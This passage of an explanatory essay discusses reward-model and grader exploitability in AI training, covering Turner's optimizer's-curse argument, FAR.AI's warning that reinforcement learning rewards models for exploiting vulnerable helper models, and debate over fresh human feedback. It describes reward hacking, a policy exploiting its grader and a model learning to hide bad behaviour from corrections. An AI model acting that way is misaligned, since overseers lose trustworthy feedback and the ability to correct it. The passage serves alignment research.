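Fort's account implies that a grader should be easy to attack, because a 1,000-token text carries up to about 15,600 bits and a score is a single number. Taken literally, a ratio of eight bits of input per bit of output would let an attacker set a 16-bit score by replacing eight or nine tokens. Tamber and colleagues' attacks needed at least 49 edits just to make a rejected answer score higher than a preferred one. The searches and models differ, but the simple ratio evidently doesn't hold for reward models.

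### Turner's case against searching for the best score

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that nobody should design an AI whose safety depends on a grader that can't be fooled. Turner was criticizing a design in which one part of the AI proposes plans, a grader rates them, and the first part is motivated only to find the highest-rated plan. Any sufficiently overrated plan will beat the good ones, so such an AI is looking for adversarial inputs to its own grader.

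Turner connects this to the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the best-rated option to be overrated. Suppose all plans are equally good and the grader's errors are independent and normal, with standard deviation 1. The top-rated plan is overrated by 0.85 on average if the AI compares three plans, 3.2 if it compares a thousand and 4.9 if it compares a million. This error grows slowly because large errors are very rare in a normal distribution. If the grader also overrates one plan in a million by 100 points, a search through five million random plans will return one of these overrated plans more than 99% of the time.

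Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an AI of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even for a grader somewhat smarter than the AI. This is a judgement about what people will manage to build, and geometry doesn't prove it. Turner accepts that a grader that approves only a short list of known plans has nothing to exploit, but such a grader can't help find plans that people couldn't have specified. Turner also thinks the problem should be mild when the AI has few actions to choose from.

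The argument is about what a trained AI is trying to do, and Turner explicitly says it does not cover the use of a grader in training. Rewards shape a policy's habits, but the policy need not end up aiming for high scores. Turner compares a child who wants to work hard with one who wants their mother to rate them as hard-working, and only the second child gains from fooling her.

One critic replied that this moves the difficulty to training. If the trainers accidentally reward pictures of diamonds, the AI may come to value pictures of diamonds, and a capable AI would pursue that goal just as effectively. The critic added that a grader only has to be robust enough that this particular AI can't exploit it. Turner answered that slightly wrong values do less harm than a slightly wrong grader, because an AI acting on its values isn't searching for the cases where they go wrong. That seems right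 for small errors, but the error in the critic's example is large. The AI wants the wrong thing, and building it without an internal grader doesn't prevent that.

### Gleave's worry and the case for fresh feedback

Adam Gleave, of the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, is concerned about training itself. FAR.AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that most plans for aligning a powerful AI use helper models to train or check it, that these helpers are exploitable by default, and that reinforcement learning rewards the main model for exploiting them. The essay rates the risk as high for training on a learned reward model and low to medium for imitating human examples, where the main model gains little by fooling anyone.

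The essay's strongest evidence that skill doesn't bring robustness is an adversary that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in 97% of games after training with less than 14% of the computing power used for KataGo. The essay also notes that reward models for language can score gibberish highly, even when developers update them during training. It estimates a 20% chance that someone solves adversarial robustness before AI transforms the world and a 35% chance that nobody ever does, and it is open about both numbers being subjective.

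Another researcher replied to Gleave that a reward model only has to be right about the kind of text the current policy writes, not about every possible text. When the policy starts to exploit an error, the exploit appears in the outputs that people review, their feedback corrects the reward model, and training continues. On this view, a vulnerable reward model makes training less efficient, because training needs human feedback more often, but doesn't make it fail.

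Tamber and colleagues' RLHF results give this reply some support, even though they didn't refresh the feedback during training. At the weaker of two KL penalties, a policy trained with an 8-billion-parameter reward model without special protection against attacks still beat the original model in 55.5% of comparisons and lost 39.2%. Replacing that reward model with an adversarially trained one helped a little more. At the same penalty, the resulting policy won 46.3% of comparisons against the first policy and lost 42.6%, and it moved less far from the original model. Another language model judged all these comparisons, and it may share some of the reward models' errors.

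The KL calculation shows why the timing of feedback matters. If a policy can move by a KL divergence of D between rounds of feedback, it can shift all its probability into a set that started with probability e^(−D). To find such a set before the policy moves, people would have to review about e^D random outputs, which is about 20 for D = 3, 22,000 for D = 10 and nearly 500 million for D = 20. If people instead review the policy's outputs after each short move, an exploit that has become common shows up in the first few. Frequent feedback therefore makes the search manageable, provided that fixing one error doesn't expose the next.

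Gleave accepted much of this for ordinary RLHF. Gleave wrote that, at worst, the policy would bounce from one adversarial output to another, which would make it useless but probably not dangerous. But Gleave argued that if people have to correct most exploits one by one, the feedback needed might grow exponentially with the difficulty of the task, whereas it would grow only linearly with a grader that generalised well. Gleave also expects that teaching a model to outperform people will take much more reinforcement learning than bringing out skills it already has, and that human feedback won't arrive fast enough to keep up.

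The other researcher pointed out that the same amount of feedback currently achieves more with better models, and that developers have strong commercial reasons to keep improving it. Neither side had measurements of how the cost changes with task difficulty.

Fresh feedback also depends on people noticing the exploit. Gleave's objection is strongest for work too complex for people to judge without help from other models, which may have errors of their own. Gleave also worries that a period of rewarding bad behaviour could have lasting effects. Later corrections might remove the behaviour, or they might teach the model to hide it better.

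Gleave suggested a procedure that would avoid rewarding the exploit at all. Developers would train a policy against the current reward model, ask people to rate the policy's outputs, and update the reward model. They would then return the policy to its earlier checkpoint and train it again, repeating the cycle until people approved of the result. Gleave expected this to need much more feedback than ordinary RLHF, and proposed using the difference to measure the burden of a vulnerable reward model.
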